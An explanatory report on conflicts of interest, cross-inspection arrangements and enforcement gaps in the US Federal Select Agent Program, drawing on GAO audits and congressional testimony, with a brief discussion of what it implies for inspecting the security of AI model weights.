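# Conflicts of Interest and Inspection Weaknesses in the Federal Select Agent Program, and Their Lessons for Inspecting AI Weight Security

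## What is the Federal Select Agent Program, and how is its oversight judged?

The Federal Select Agent Program is the United States government's system for registering and inspecting laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Two agencies run it jointly: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Each agency has an office for this work. The offices' official names have changed over the years, so they are called the CDC component and the APHIS component here.

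A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that federal rules list as a potential severe threat to human, animal or plant health, or to animal or plant products. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and a bacterium that causes wilt in crops. Before listing a human agent, HHS must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. USDA applies similar criteria to agents that threaten animals and plants, and also considers their effect on the marketability of farm products. The two departments must review the list at least every two years. It had 66 entries in March 2017, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the program by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Thirteen were Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest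 risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold them face stricter security rules.

The program is unusual in American laboratory oversight because it has the force of law. Apart from the program's rules, no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes the rest of the oversight as a mixture of guidance, self-governance and conditions attached to federal grants, most of which do not apply to privately funded research. The program does cover private companies, which must register if they hold a select agent.

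### Origins in terrorism

Congress built the program in steps, each after a security scare. In the first scare, someone in the United States unlawfully obtained the plague bacterium by mail order. Congress then directed HHS, in section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, to list dangerous agents and set procedures for transferring them. HHS gave the job to CDC, which required laboratories that transferred listed agents to register. A laboratory that stored anthrax but never transferred it did not have to register.

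Congress closed that gap after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax attacks the following month. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could access select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended regulation from transfer to possession and use. It also gave USDA authority comparable to that of HHS over agents that threaten animals and plants, and required the two departments to coordinate where their agents overlapped. USDA delegated its authority to APHIS. In July 2010, an executive order directed the departments to sort the list into tiers by risk, consider shortening it, and set physical security standards for the agents in the top tier. They did so in rules published in October 2012.

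GAO starts the program's history with the 1996 law, but the program's own annual report for 2024 dates its inception to 2003. When officials cite the program's record "since inception", they therefore leave out the earlier, narrower scheme.

The program regulates both safety, which protects workers and the public from accidental exposure, and security, which protects the pathogen from loss, theft and misuse. Experts consulted by GAO generally agreed that it had historically put more weight on security because it was created in response to terrorist incidents, and senior APHIS officials told GAO that security was what Congress had mandated.

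### Who regulates what

CDC regulates the agents that threaten people, such as Ebola virus. APHIS regulates those that threaten animals, plants or products made from them, such as foot-and-mouth disease virus. Both agencies regulate the "overlap agents" that threaten both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium.

A laboratory that will hold only human agents must register with CDC, and one that will hold only animal or plant agents must register with APHIS. A laboratory with overlap agents, or with a mixture from the two lists, may choose either agency. The agency that registers the laboratory becomes its lead agency, which handles all dealings with the laboratory and coordinates with the other agency. At the end of 2024, 50 laboratories held agents regulated solely by the agency that was not their lead, and both agencies oversaw them. CDC was the lead agency for 39 of these laboratories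 and APHIS for 11. The choice of lead agency matters mainly because CDC and APHIS both own registered laboratories.

### One laboratory's path through the system

Suppose a university wants to study the plague bacterium, a Tier 1 agent on the human list. It applies to CDC with a form describing the facility, the agents, the people who will have access to them, the work and the rooms it will use. The university must name a responsible official, who answers for compliance. It must also write a security plan to guard against unauthorized access, theft, loss and release, and a biosafety plan suited to the agent's risk.

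Everyone who will have access then goes through a check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI searches records electronically for a fixed set of legal bars, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use and unlawful presence in the United States. Approval lasts three years. Few people fail. The FBI identified 18 "restricted persons" in 2024, when the program granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals, and it identified between 10 and 30 a year from 2015 to 2023. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. This kind of search can find a past offense but is poorly suited to finding a scientist with a clean record who has been bribed or recruited.

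The program then requires an on-site inspection before it issues a certificate. Inspectors work from checklists based on the select agent regulations, the standard federal biosafety manual and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health. They read plans, inventories and training records, examine the rooms and interview staff. An inspection may take two inspectors about two days at a small laboratory, or ten inspectors two weeks at a large complex. The program aims to process the final inspection report and send it to the laboratory within 30 business days, according to its summary of report processing for 2025.

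Once the university meets every requirement, it receives a certificate of registration, valid for at most three years. Registration can take years. Of the 15 new applications the program reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two in 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, because they must have a compliant laboratory ready to inspect, so these figures are weak evidence that the program is slow.

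The certificate covers only the work described in it. The university needs an amendment before it can add an agent, open another room or change its experiments. The program reviewed and approved 960 amendments in 2024, more than half of them for changes to work it had already approved. The university also needs authorization before it ships a sample to another laboratory, and it must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

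Inspectors generally return 12 to 18 months after the first inspection for a narrower verification inspection, which concentrates on particular areas such as security, biosafety and earlier deficiencies. In February 2017, the program decided to conduct all verification inspections without notice. A loss, a significant release or a serious uncorrected deficiency leads to a compliance inspection. The program also aims to inspect laboratories at the highest of the four biosafety levels every year. For significant violations, it can suspend or revoke a registration. It can also refer the case to an office that can investigate and fine, or to the FBI.

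A comprehensive renewal inspection completes the three-year cycle. If the university gives up its registration instead, it must document that it destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory.

### How large the program is

GAO's audit used counts from December 2016, when there were 276 registered laboratories. One registration may cover several laboratories, so the number of individual laboratories is higher. CDC was the lead agency for 238 of the 276 registered laboratories and APHIS for the other 38. About half, 142, were registered for Tier 1 agents.

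The program's 2024 annual report, released in September 2025, was still the newest edition listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026. At the end of 2024, 230 laboratories were registered, 46 fewer than in GAO's count. CDC was the lead agency for 193 of them and APHIS for 37, and almost all of the drop was among CDC's laboratories. The Tier 1 share hardly changed, at 52 percent (119 laboratories). CDC carried out 119 of the program's 196 inspections that year, APHIS carried out 24, and the two agencies conducted 53 together.

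Universities and other academic institutions held 36 percent of registrations in 2024, state and local governments 29 percent, companies 17 percent, federal agencies 13 percent and private non-profit bodies 5 percent. There were 8,902 people with approval to handle select agents, some at more than one place. Federal laboratories accounted for about 30 percent of the access approvals in force, so the federal share of registrations understates how much of the work is done inside the federal government. CDC's and APHIS's own laboratories are only part of that federal group.

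### The five elements GAO used

Members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked GAO to review whether the oversight of select agents was effective, and GAO began its 2017 report with three recent lapses. In 2014 federal staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security learned that a private laboratory had repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to one of its training centers. Agency documents record no infection, severe illness or death from any of these lapses.

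GAO assessed the program's oversight against five elements of effective oversight that it had used earlier to review nuclear safety at the Department of Energy and oil and gas management. In both fields, a serious accident is unlikely but would have far-reaching effects. GAO found shortcomings in all five elements of the program's oversight.

| Element | What the overseer should have | GAO's judgement of the program in 2017 |
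|---|---|---|
| Independence | A structure distinct and separate from the entities it oversees | Not independent of all the laboratories it oversees |
| Ability to perform reviews | The access and working knowledge to review compliance | Regular reviews, which may miss the activities with the highest risk |
| Technical expertise | Enough expert staff for sound safety and security assessments | More staff and better training, with gaps remaining |
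| Transparency | A practice of giving key information to those most affected | Improving since 2016, but still limited |
| Enforcement authority | Clear and sufficient power to require compliance | Authority in place, with concerns about clarity and consistency still open |

Independence here refers to where the overseer sits on the organization chart, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. GAO therefore did not need to find that any inspector had gone easy on a colleague to reach its verdict. The five elements describe conditions that GAO considers necessary for good oversight. They do not measure results such as thefts or infections, so a regulator could meet all five and still have a disaster, or fail several and avoid one by luck.

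GAO discussed the elements with senior officials from both components of the program, two professional societies in microbiology and biosafety, and outside experts, all of whom generally agreed that the elements suited the program. An agency has a harder time dismissing an unfavorable finding when its own officials have accepted the criteria.

GAO describes its assessment against the elements as qualitative, and it gave no scores. Between July 2016 and October 2017, its staff read the laws, regulations, inspection checklists and agreements between the two agencies, examined inspection data, and interviewed program leaders and inspectors. Much of the opinion in GAO's report came from two other sources.

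In January 2017, GAO convened a two-day meeting of 18 experts with the help of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy chose them from about 45 nominees, excluding the program's federal employees and contractors. Their fields ranged from microbiology to nuclear and airline safety. GAO's process cleared all 18 of conflicts of interest, but they included officials of the British and Canadian regulators, whose systems the same audit describes as alternatives, and the director of a Texas laboratory that works with select agents. These members were invited for their experience, but they were not neutral observers. The meeting was not designed to produce a formal consensus, though GAO reported general agreement on several themes.

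GAO also interviewed representatives of 18 registered laboratories, chosen to cover different sectors, biosafety levels and lead agencies. It warns that their views cannot be generalized to other laboratories. When the audit reports that "many" representatives complained about something, the complaint is worth investigating, but it cannot show how common the problem was. Findings based on documents, such as who reported to whom or which agency led a given inspection, are firmer. HHS and USDA agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations, which suggests that the basic facts were not in serious dispute.

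### Why the program serves as a model for protecting AI

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, points out that a thief who copies them can run the model, get around the developer's protections, and use its capabilities at a fraction of the training cost. Select agents can also be copied. GAO's experts warned that someone could secretly take material from a vial and grow more of it without the inventory controls detecting the theft. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites the select agent rules as a precedent for background checks on AI developers' staff and for records of who has access to a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, favors tiered access to weights and broader vetting that also covers finances and foreign contacts. Someone needs to check measures like these, and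 the research organization RAND lists government-enforced standards for high-risk developers as one possible model for AI security.

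## When do CDC and USDA inspect their own laboratories?

CDC and APHIS own some of the laboratories that the program regulates, which is why GAO judged the program not fully independent. CDC inspected its own laboratories for about nine years. Since 2012, the two agencies have moved to leading inspections of each other's laboratories. But each agency's inspectors may still join visits to its own laboratories, and CDC leads inspections of laboratories that belong to other parts of its department.

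This conflict of interest affects few laboratories, because federal agencies hold a small share of registrations and CDC and APHIS own only some of those. But these few may matter more than their number suggests, because federal agencies run many of the laboratories registered at the highest biosafety level. The Federal Select Agent Program listed eight such laboratories in an overview of its 2023 inspections, and federal agencies ran five of them.

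### Manager, agency and department

People who say the program "inspects itself" can mean different things, depending on how high in the organization the inspectors and the laboratory first share a superior.

A same-manager conflict exists when the inspection office and the laboratory answer to one manager within the agency. That manager can influence the inspectors' budget and careers, and may be blamed for what they find. In a same-agency conflict, the office and the laboratory are in different divisions with different managers, and the head of the agency is the first person above both. In a same-department conflict, they belong to different agencies, and only the department's leadership oversees both. The pressure on an inspector should weaken as the shared superior becomes more distant, but some remains even at the department level, because a scandal at any HHS laboratory embarrasses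 the Secretary of HHS.

The known cases come mainly from GAO's 2017 audit. One involves the Agricultural Research Service, USDA's research agency, which is separate from APHIS.

| Conflict | Known cases |
|---|---|
| Same manager | The APHIS component and a suite of APHIS laboratories, until 2013. In 2017 one complex of APHIS laboratories still shared a division with the component, but CDC led its inspections. |
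| Same agency | CDC at CDC laboratories, 2003 to 2012. APHIS at APHIS laboratories, with no rule against it until March 2015, and against the rule in December 2015. APHIS in May 2015 at a laboratory run partly by APHIS scientists. |
| Same department | APHIS at an Agricultural Research Service laboratory, November 2015. CDC at HHS laboratories outside CDC. |

### From the 2002 letter to the 2015 amendment

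GAO's *CDC's Oversight of the Select Agent Program* (2002), a letter written after the anthrax attacks, identified weaknesses in how CDC inspected and approved laboratories and monitored shipments of select agents, and recommended proper internal controls. GAO's published summary of the letter does not mention conflicts of interest, but its 2017 audit cites the letter among past concerns about conflicts of interest and separation of duties. HHS's inspector general, who audits the department from within, had also raised such concerns.

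CDC responded in 2003 by moving its component into an office for terrorism preparedness, chosen because it had no registered laboratories. The component's director reported to the head of that office, who reported to the CDC director. This meant that the inspectors and the laboratories they inspected did not share a manager below the CDC director, but both still belonged to CDC. At a November 2017 hearing, Samuel Edwin, who then directed the component, agreed that CDC had inspected its own laboratories from 2003 to 2012 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Concerns Over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens*, hearing transcript, 2018).

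In 2012 CDC and APHIS signed a memorandum of understanding under which APHIS would provide the lead inspector for every inspection of a CDC laboratory. Edwin agreed that CDC had signed it after the press and the committee objected to CDC inspecting itself. GAO similarly observed that the program had generally reduced conflicts of interest in response to outside complaints and had never formally assessed them on its own initiative.

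APHIS's inspection component originally reported to a director whose division included laboratories that the component inspected. This is the clearest documented case of one manager overseeing both the inspectors and the laboratories they inspected. Starting in 2013, APHIS moved the component under senior managers who did not oversee registered laboratories and gave the component's director a direct line to the APHIS administrator. APHIS officials conceded to GAO that these changes did not fully remove the appearance of a conflict, because the organization chart still placed the component under Veterinary Services, a larger branch of APHIS.

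APHIS had not documented its direct reporting line either. Freeda Isaac, who directed the APHIS component, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that she briefed the administrator in person every month. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who testified for GAO, replied that without a document nobody could know whether the reporting line operated as described. APHIS supplied the document in April 2018. It requires a monthly meeting with the administrator's office, and incidents at APHIS's own laboratories must be reported directly to that office.

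The 2012 memorandum covered only CDC's laboratories. CDC and APHIS did not amend it until March 2015, when they gave CDC the lead at all USDA-owned laboratories. Isaac could not explain the three-year gap when committee staff asked a week before the hearing. By the day of the hearing, her explanation was that APHIS had doubted whether CDC had legal authority over APHIS laboratories holding agents that only USDA regulates. After consulting its lawyers, APHIS decided that CDC could oversee such an inspection and sign the report, as long as APHIS took part.

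That explanation is plausible, because the law divides authority between the departments according to the agent. But on the reading Isaac described, APHIS has to take part in inspecting its own laboratories, because CDC cannot inspect a laboratory that holds only USDA agents without APHIS inspectors.

### The three inspections APHIS led anyway

After the amendment, APHIS led at least three inspections that CDC should have led. These took place in May 2015 at a laboratory run by scientists from the Agricultural Research Service and APHIS, in November at a laboratory owned by the Agricultural Research Service, and in December at a laboratory owned by APHIS.

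APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. That is plausible for May, when the amendment was two months old. By December it had been in force for nine months, and the program still did not check inspection teams against the memorandum when scheduling inspections. GAO criticized the lack of this check but did not accuse the inspectors of leniency at any of the three laboratories. It reported no case after 2012 in which CDC led an inspection of a CDC laboratory.

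Some press coverage made the arrangement sound worse than it was. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported after the hearing that agencies such as CDC decide for themselves whether their work is safe, "without any independent oversight", though the same article later describes the agreement between CDC and APHIS to inspect each other's laboratories. APHIS, which belongs to a different department from CDC, had led inspections at CDC's laboratories since 2012, and outsiders had audited the program repeatedly. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Historical Program Reviews & Reports* lists 17 audits and related reports by GAO and the two departments' inspectors general, covering the program and high-containment laboratories more generally. However, audits don't replace inspections, and APHIS is not independent of the program in GAO's sense.

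The article opens with an accident in June 2014, when CDC staff moved anthrax bacteria they wrongly believed were dead into a laboratory not equipped for live anthrax. CDC monitored 81 people, none of whom became infected. APHIS had taken the lead in inspecting CDC laboratories two years earlier, so self-inspection cannot be the whole explanation. Either the APHIS-led inspections missed the weakness or an ordinary inspection was unlikely to find it.

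### Why cross-inspection is only partial

When APHIS leads an inspection at a CDC laboratory, CDC inspectors still take part because they know the human pathogens. APHIS inspectors may join inspections of USDA laboratories for a similar reason. Some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they sometimes lacked the knowledge to carry out every part of an inspection and depended on CDC inspectors for those parts. GAO considered this a conflict-of-interest concern when the laboratory belonged to CDC. An APHIS inspector may lead such an inspection but be unable to check a CDC employee's judgement of whether the laboratory handles Ebola virus safely.

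The APHIS component is also much smaller than CDC's. In August 2017 APHIS had 11 inspector positions, up from 7 in 2015, while CDC had 51, of which 7 were vacant. APHIS had generally relied on CDC to train its inspectors, so they learned much of the job from the agency they were supposed to check. The program has since developed joint training courses, which should narrow the gap in knowledge.

At the hearing, Denigan-Macauley raised a more general worry with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, that the community is small and the two agencies' staff are present on each other's inspections. Timothy Persons, the GAO chief scientist who directed the audit, told the Center for Public Integrity in an interview that he doubted the agencies were independent enough to enforce the rules when necessary. He objected to people being "an operator last week, a regulator this week" and then returning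 to their old role.

Edwin's testimony gives some support to that worry, though he meant it as a point in the program's favor. He said that most of CDC's inspectors had come from laboratories that work with select agents, and that about 65 percent had doctorates. Inspectors with years of laboratory experience will notice things that a general inspector would miss, but they may also find it harder to report a former colleague's violations.

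Cross-inspection might also encourage leniency, because CDC and APHIS inspect each other's laboratories and a severe report by one could prompt a severe report by the other. GAO documented no such bargain. An inspector from outside both agencies would not have this reason for leniency, since it would have no laboratory of its own to protect.

Cross-inspection also does not extend beyond each agency's own laboratories. CDC's component leads inspections at laboratories owned by other parts of HHS, which also includes the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. CDC officials told GAO that nobody perceives a conflict in this arrangement. Their view is reasonable in that a CDC inspector does not work for the head of the National Institutes of Health. But CDC has a stake in whether it is judged to have a conflict, and GAO recorded the officials' explanation without endorsing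 it.

Outsiders cannot use the program's published figures to check compliance with any of these rules. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 198 inspections in 2023, of which 50 were joint, with CDC leading 35 and APHIS 15. The overview does not break the numbers down by who owns the laboratory, so they are consistent with either full compliance or a repeat of 2015.

### The case for keeping inspectors inside the two agencies

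Program officials defended the structure on several grounds, and many laboratory representatives and some of GAO's experts agreed with them.

With one exception, the laboratories that CDC and APHIS own are in different divisions from the inspectors, so a CDC inspector who criticizes a CDC laboratory is not criticizing their own supervisor. Edwin said he could go straight to the CDC director when he needed to. CDC had also assessed risks across the agency and did not identify structural independence as a key concern for its part of the program.

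Access to scientists is perhaps the strongest argument. Inspectors may encounter an unfamiliar technique or piece of equipment during an inspection, and specialists within CDC and APHIS can explain it. The program also drew on CDC scientists when it wrote guidance for laboratories. Isaac told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that inspectors have to understand the research to judge whether a laboratory is using an agent properly. She added that nearby experts help the program put urgent regulations into effect quickly.

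A large host agency can also provide money and administrative staff. When APHIS found that its component of the program needed more people, it used a contingency fund to fill the positions. A small standalone regulator might have had to wait for its next budget.

Finally, officials said that CDC's component could switch from inspecting to responding in an emergency without asking another agency for help, because it shared an office with CDC's emergency operations. They said this helped in 2015, when the program had to respond to the Defense Department's shipments of live anthrax bacteria.

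These advantages are real, but officials' own accounts weaken some of them. Officials told GAO that they tried not to rely too heavily on their agencies' other scientists because that could itself look like a conflict of interest, so the program was already giving up part of the benefit. Inspectors also have to compete with their agency's scientists for training funds, and priority goes to people who present at conferences, which inspectors rarely do. Denigan-Macauley noted that CDC and APHIS still set the budgets, and that the program is one small activity among many they must consider. When Isaac described the benefits of shared expertise, Representative Joe Barton answered that an independent agency could obtain it too.

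A larger problem with the defence is that it gives little reason for CDC to help judge CDC's own laboratories. It gives reasons for housing inspectors inside CDC and APHIS, but most of them concern the roughly 200 laboratories that neither agency owns. An agency could keep its experts, funds and emergency office while someone else inspected the few laboratories it owns. Switzerland did something similar when it permanently transferred inspection of the laboratory in its regulator's own hierarchy to another jurisdiction.

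There is also no direct evidence that the structure made any inspection lenient. Representative Morgan Griffith, who chaired the hearing, said that HHS's inspector general had told the committee in 2015 that CDC had more referrals for violations than any other entity. This suggests that the CDC component was not consistently shielding its own agency, but it is weak evidence because CDC may have had more violations to refer, and a referral does not necessarily lead to a penalty. A better test would compare what inspectors found at CDC laboratories before and after APHIS took the lead in 2012. GAO did not make this comparison and based its criticism on the organization chart and the breached memorandum.

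### What GAO asked for and what the agencies did

GAO addressed all 11 of its recommendations to CDC or APHIS officials and did not ask Congress to create an independent body. Five of the recommendations concerned independence. In one, GAO asked APHIS to document its reporting line. In two, it asked the agencies to make sure they followed their own memorandum, and in the other two, it asked them to regularly assess the risks posed by the program's structure, for example by commissioning external reviews.

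The confusion may come from the hearing, where members of Congress went further than GAO had. Barton asked why Congress couldn't merge the two inspection groups into a separate agency. Denigan-Macauley called that feasible but said GAO had not studied it enough to know the cost. She later said GAO had not recommended any specific structural change and wanted the agencies to consider the alternatives.

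All 11 recommendations now have the status "closed – implemented". For the five on independence, the agencies took steps that satisfied GAO, but GAO had not asked them to make the program structurally independent. A fact sheet from CDC (2026) still describes the program as managed by a CDC division, with APHIS as a partner.

The most concrete change was a joint procedure for cross-inspection, which the program finalized in December 2017. The two directors meet every two weeks to plan inspections. According to the program, staff verify that the right agency is leading before they finalize the schedule, again before the inspection, and in a briefing afterwards. Such a check, if staff had carried it out, would have caught the December 2015 inspection of APHIS's own laboratory.

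The December 2017 procedure would probably not have stopped the inspection of the Agricultural Research Service laboratory a month earlier, because the rule appears to have narrowed. The March 2015 amendment gave CDC the lead at all USDA laboratories, but in July 2017 CDC officials told GAO that the program planned to limit this to laboratories owned by APHIS. GAO describes the December 2017 procedure as giving CDC the lead at "APHIS-owned entities" and as consistent with the memorandum. This implies that the agencies had carried out the plan, although GAO does not quote a revised memorandum or give its date.

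Under the narrower rule, APHIS's actions in November 2015 would no longer be a breach, but the December inspection still would be. Whether the May inspection would be a breach depends on who owned the laboratory, and GAO says only who ran it. Isaac's November 2017 testimony was already consistent with the narrower rule. She said that CDC accompanied APHIS on inspections of USDA laboratories where APHIS had concerns, although the 2015 amendment had put CDC in the lead.

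The agencies could defend the change. APHIS does not run the Agricultural Research Service, and its administrator gains little from a clean report on that agency's laboratories. The narrower rule also treats the two departments alike, since the memorandum never gave APHIS the lead at HHS laboratories outside CDC. Still, the agencies had adopted the wider rule themselves, and within three years they appear to have dropped the part that covered conflicts within a department. GAO reported the plan without giving a reason for it, and later cited the narrower procedure as grounds for closing its recommendations.

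The program also commissioned an external review of the risks created by its position inside CDC and APHIS. The review was complete by March 2019 and made eight recommendations for improving independence. By September 2020, according to GAO, the program had realigned APHIS's reporting structure, documented how it makes decisions and started a quality assurance initiative. The realignment suggests that the changes APHIS began in 2013 had not been enough. GAO does not list the eight recommendations, so it is hard to tell how many these steps addressed.

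The review does not appear to be public. It is not on the program's list of historical reviews or its list of recent ones, *Program Reviews & Reports*, although the program last updated both in September 2020, about 18 months after the review was finished. It is probably not the same document as *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, another outside study for the program, by Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia, a federally funded research laboratory, examined risk assessment in select agent laboratories and how other industries oversee serious hazards, and reported five findings.

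GAO had asked for regular assessments, so a single review was not enough. For later assessments, GAO relied on a senior program official's statement that an independent board would regularly assess the risks posed by the program's structure. GAO's account does not name the board or its members or give a starting date, and it is unconfirmed whether the program ever set up the board.

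## Are government laboratories punished less, and can outsiders tell?

By 2017, neither of the offices that can fine a laboratory for breaking the select agent rules had ever fined a federal one, and HHS's inspector general had decided not to. The evidence on other penalties is more mixed. The program has suspended or revoked too few registrations to show whether it favors federal laboratories, but it failed to refer two 2014 incidents at HHS laboratories for investigation after referring similar incidents elsewhere. Outsiders can check very little of this because the program does not name the laboratories it punishes.

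### The penalties available

When the program identifies a possible violation, it has four kinds of response, which GAO described in its 2017 audit.

| Step | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | The program, if the laboratory agrees | The laboratory fixes serious or repeated violations while the program monitors it |
| Suspension, revocation or denial of registration | The program | The laboratory may not work with select agents |
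| Referral for civil penalties | HHS's inspector general, or APHIS's Investigative and Enforcement Services | A fine, a notice of violation or a closed case |
| Referral to the FBI | The FBI and the courts | Up to five years in prison, a fine or both |

A laboratory can refuse a corrective action plan, but the program may then suspend or revoke its registration. Suspension stops the laboratory's work with select agents without closing the building. At the time of the audit, civil fines could reach $250,000 per violation for an individual employee and $500,000 per violation for a laboratory. The program refers a case to the FBI if it suspects criminal negligence or intent, or if a person or activity looks suspicious.

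The two offices that can impose fines also have conflicts of interest. HHS's inspector general is in the same department as CDC's laboratories but is outside CDC. APHIS's enforcement office is part of APHIS, so if it fined an APHIS laboratory, the agency would be fining itself. Cross-inspection changes who leads the visit to such a laboratory, but the enforcement office is still part of APHIS. Isaac told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that CDC helps with enforcement at USDA laboratories that cause concern and sometimes takes enforcement action itself, which partly addresses the problem.

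The program rarely uses its stronger powers. In 2016 it carried out 181 inspections and received 177 reports of potential exposures. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it suspended four registrations that year, three after inspections and one after a confidential complaint. It placed five more laboratories in corrective action programs because they had trouble decontaminating waste, kept inaccurate records or broke workplace safety rules.

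### Ten suspensions, one of them federal

From 2003 through 2016, the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations for violations, and only one belonged to a federal laboratory. GAO gave this as an example of inconsistent enforcement. If GAO's count includes the same four suspensions from 2016, the program suspended or revoked only six registrations, federal or otherwise, from 2003 through 2015.

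Whether one in ten is lenient depends on how many registered laboratories are federal. GAO's data for December 2016 do not break down all 276 laboratories by type of owner, but they do break down the 221 registered at the second-highest biosafety level. Of those, 29, or 13 percent, were federal. Federal agencies also held 13 percent of all registrations in 2024.

Suppose that a share *p* of registered laboratories is federal and that each of the ten sanctions was equally likely to fall on any laboratory. The chance that at most one of the ten falls on a federal laboratory is then:

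(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9

The first term is the chance of no federal cases, and the second is the chance of exactly one. With *p* at 29/221, they add up to about 0.61, so equal treatment would produce one federal case or none about six times in ten. The average would be 1.3 federal cases. If the true federal share of registrations were 15 percent, the chance of one case or none would be 0.54. The share would have to be about 39 percent for that chance to fall to 5 percent, a common threshold for calling a result surprising.

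The equal-chance assumption may be wrong, because federal laboratories tend to be large. They accounted for about 30 percent of access approvals in 2024. If the risk of a sanction depends on how many people work with select agents, 0.30 is a better value for *p*, and the chance of at most one federal case falls to 0.15. The lower probability makes bias more plausible but is still not strong evidence of it.

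The count also doesn't show that the program treats federal laboratories the same as others. If the program sanctioned federal laboratories at half the rate of others, the chance of exactly one federal case in ten would be 36 percent, compared with 37 percent under equal treatment.

The calculation also doesn't account for how often each group broke the rules. Griffith said that CDC had the most referrals for violations, so some federal laboratories may have broken the rules more often than others did. If so, a fair regulator would have sanctioned federal laboratories more than their numbers alone suggest. Testing this would require a list of violations with the severity, laboratory owner and penalty for each, which the program has not published.

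### Why HHS does not fine federal laboratories

HHS has a policy of not fining federal laboratories, so no such calculation is needed to explain the absence of fines there. The 2002 act allows both departments to fine any "person" who violates the regulations, and defines "person" to include federal, state and local government bodies. But HHS told GAO that its inspector general would not fine federal laboratories, and gave two reasons.

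The first argument was that the government would gain no money overall, because one part of it would be paying another, and negotiating or disputing the fine could add costs. This is correct, but fines are not mainly meant to raise money. A penalty paid from a laboratory's own budget would still give its managers a reason to avoid the next violation. The argument also fails for individual employees, who would pay with their own money.

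The second reason was that the inspector general believed fines do less to improve compliance than other measures, such as corrective action plans. That may be true, since a fine could use up money the laboratory needs for repairs, and the managers responsible would not pay it themselves. But both points also apply to universities and state health laboratories, which HHS did not rule out fining. GAO's account of HHS's reasons includes no evidence that federal laboratories respond to fines or corrective action plans differently from other laboratories.

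USDA reached a different conclusion under the same law. It told GAO that APHIS would consider fining a federal laboratory if a fine seemed more likely than other measures, such as suspension, to bring the laboratory into compliance and deter future violations. APHIS had not fined a federal laboratory by 2017, but a laboratory's risk of being fined still depended on which department handled its case.

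HHS's policy also makes a referral mean less for a federal laboratory. Once the inspector general has ruled out a fine, the laboratory can expect a notice of violation or a closed case. CDC may have had more referrals than any other entity, as Griffith said, but none had led to a fine.

### The 2014 anthrax accident and the missing referrals

The clearest sign of unequal treatment involves failures to inactivate pathogens, which means treating them so that they can no longer cause harm but can still be studied. The best-known such failure is CDC's own anthrax accident of June 2014.

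On Friday, June 13, a scientist in a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta noticed something growing on a plate of supposedly inactivated bacteria. The rest of the sample had already gone to a lower-security CDC laboratory, the Center for Public Integrity recounted. A scientist there had used a stream of nitrogen to clean flakes off the plate holding it, which could have blown live bacteria into the air.

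CDC took a week to understand what had happened. It first sent two employees for testing. Officials then discovered that people had entered and left restricted areas without accurate records, and CDC ended up monitoring 81 people. According to a staff memo for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, as many as 84 employees might have been exposed.

CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, closed the bioterrorism laboratory and stopped all of CDC's high-containment laboratories from sending out biological material until they had adequate safeguards. The bioterrorism laboratory did not get approval to reopen until June 2015. Losing almost a year of work is a harsher penalty than many fines. But Frieden imposed it as head of the agency that owned the laboratory, and CDC's leaders and an internal CDC safety group approved the reopening. The accident therefore shows that CDC was willing to discipline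 its own laboratory, but not that the select agent program was.

In an audit published in August 2016, GAO found that the program had referred failed inactivations at various laboratories for investigation but had not referred two that occurred at HHS in 2014. GAO's summary does not identify the two incidents, but the anthrax accident fits the description. HHS and USDA had agreed that the program should handle incidents consistently, but the program had no consistent written criteria for doing so.

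This is better evidence than the count of suspensions because it compares similar failures at laboratories with different owners, but the sample is small. GAO identified 21 failed inactivations from 2003 through 2015, and the program had initially recognized only 10 of them. The incidents may also have differed in severity, and staff had no written criteria, so they could have been inconsistent for reasons unrelated to ownership. GAO concluded that the program risked inconsistent enforcement, but did not accuse anyone of protecting HHS. The program appears to have treated HHS more gently in these two cases, for unknown reasons.

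### What the Fort Detrick shutdown tests

CDC has also been severe with a federal laboratory. In July 2019, it halted select agent work at the Army's Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, over safety failures that included problems decontaminating waste water. The institute is one of the country's most prominent biodefense laboratories, so the halt counts against any claim that the program protects federal laboratories in general.

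It also bears on the worry about inspectors who used to work in the laboratories they regulate. Edwin, who directed CDC's component of the program in 2017, had helped oversee the Army institute's compliance with the select agent rules between 2008 and 2016, according to an exchange at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing. If old ties made CDC's component lenient, this institute would probably have benefited.

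The shutdown does not test the conflicts of interest that concerned GAO. The Army belongs to the Defense Department, so no manager, agency head or department secretary is responsible for both the institute and CDC's inspectors. A bad report about the Army does little harm to CDC's reputation and might even improve it. Testing the conflicts would require a case in which CDC's inspectors found equally serious problems at the National Institutes of Health, which is in the same department as CDC, or at CDC itself.

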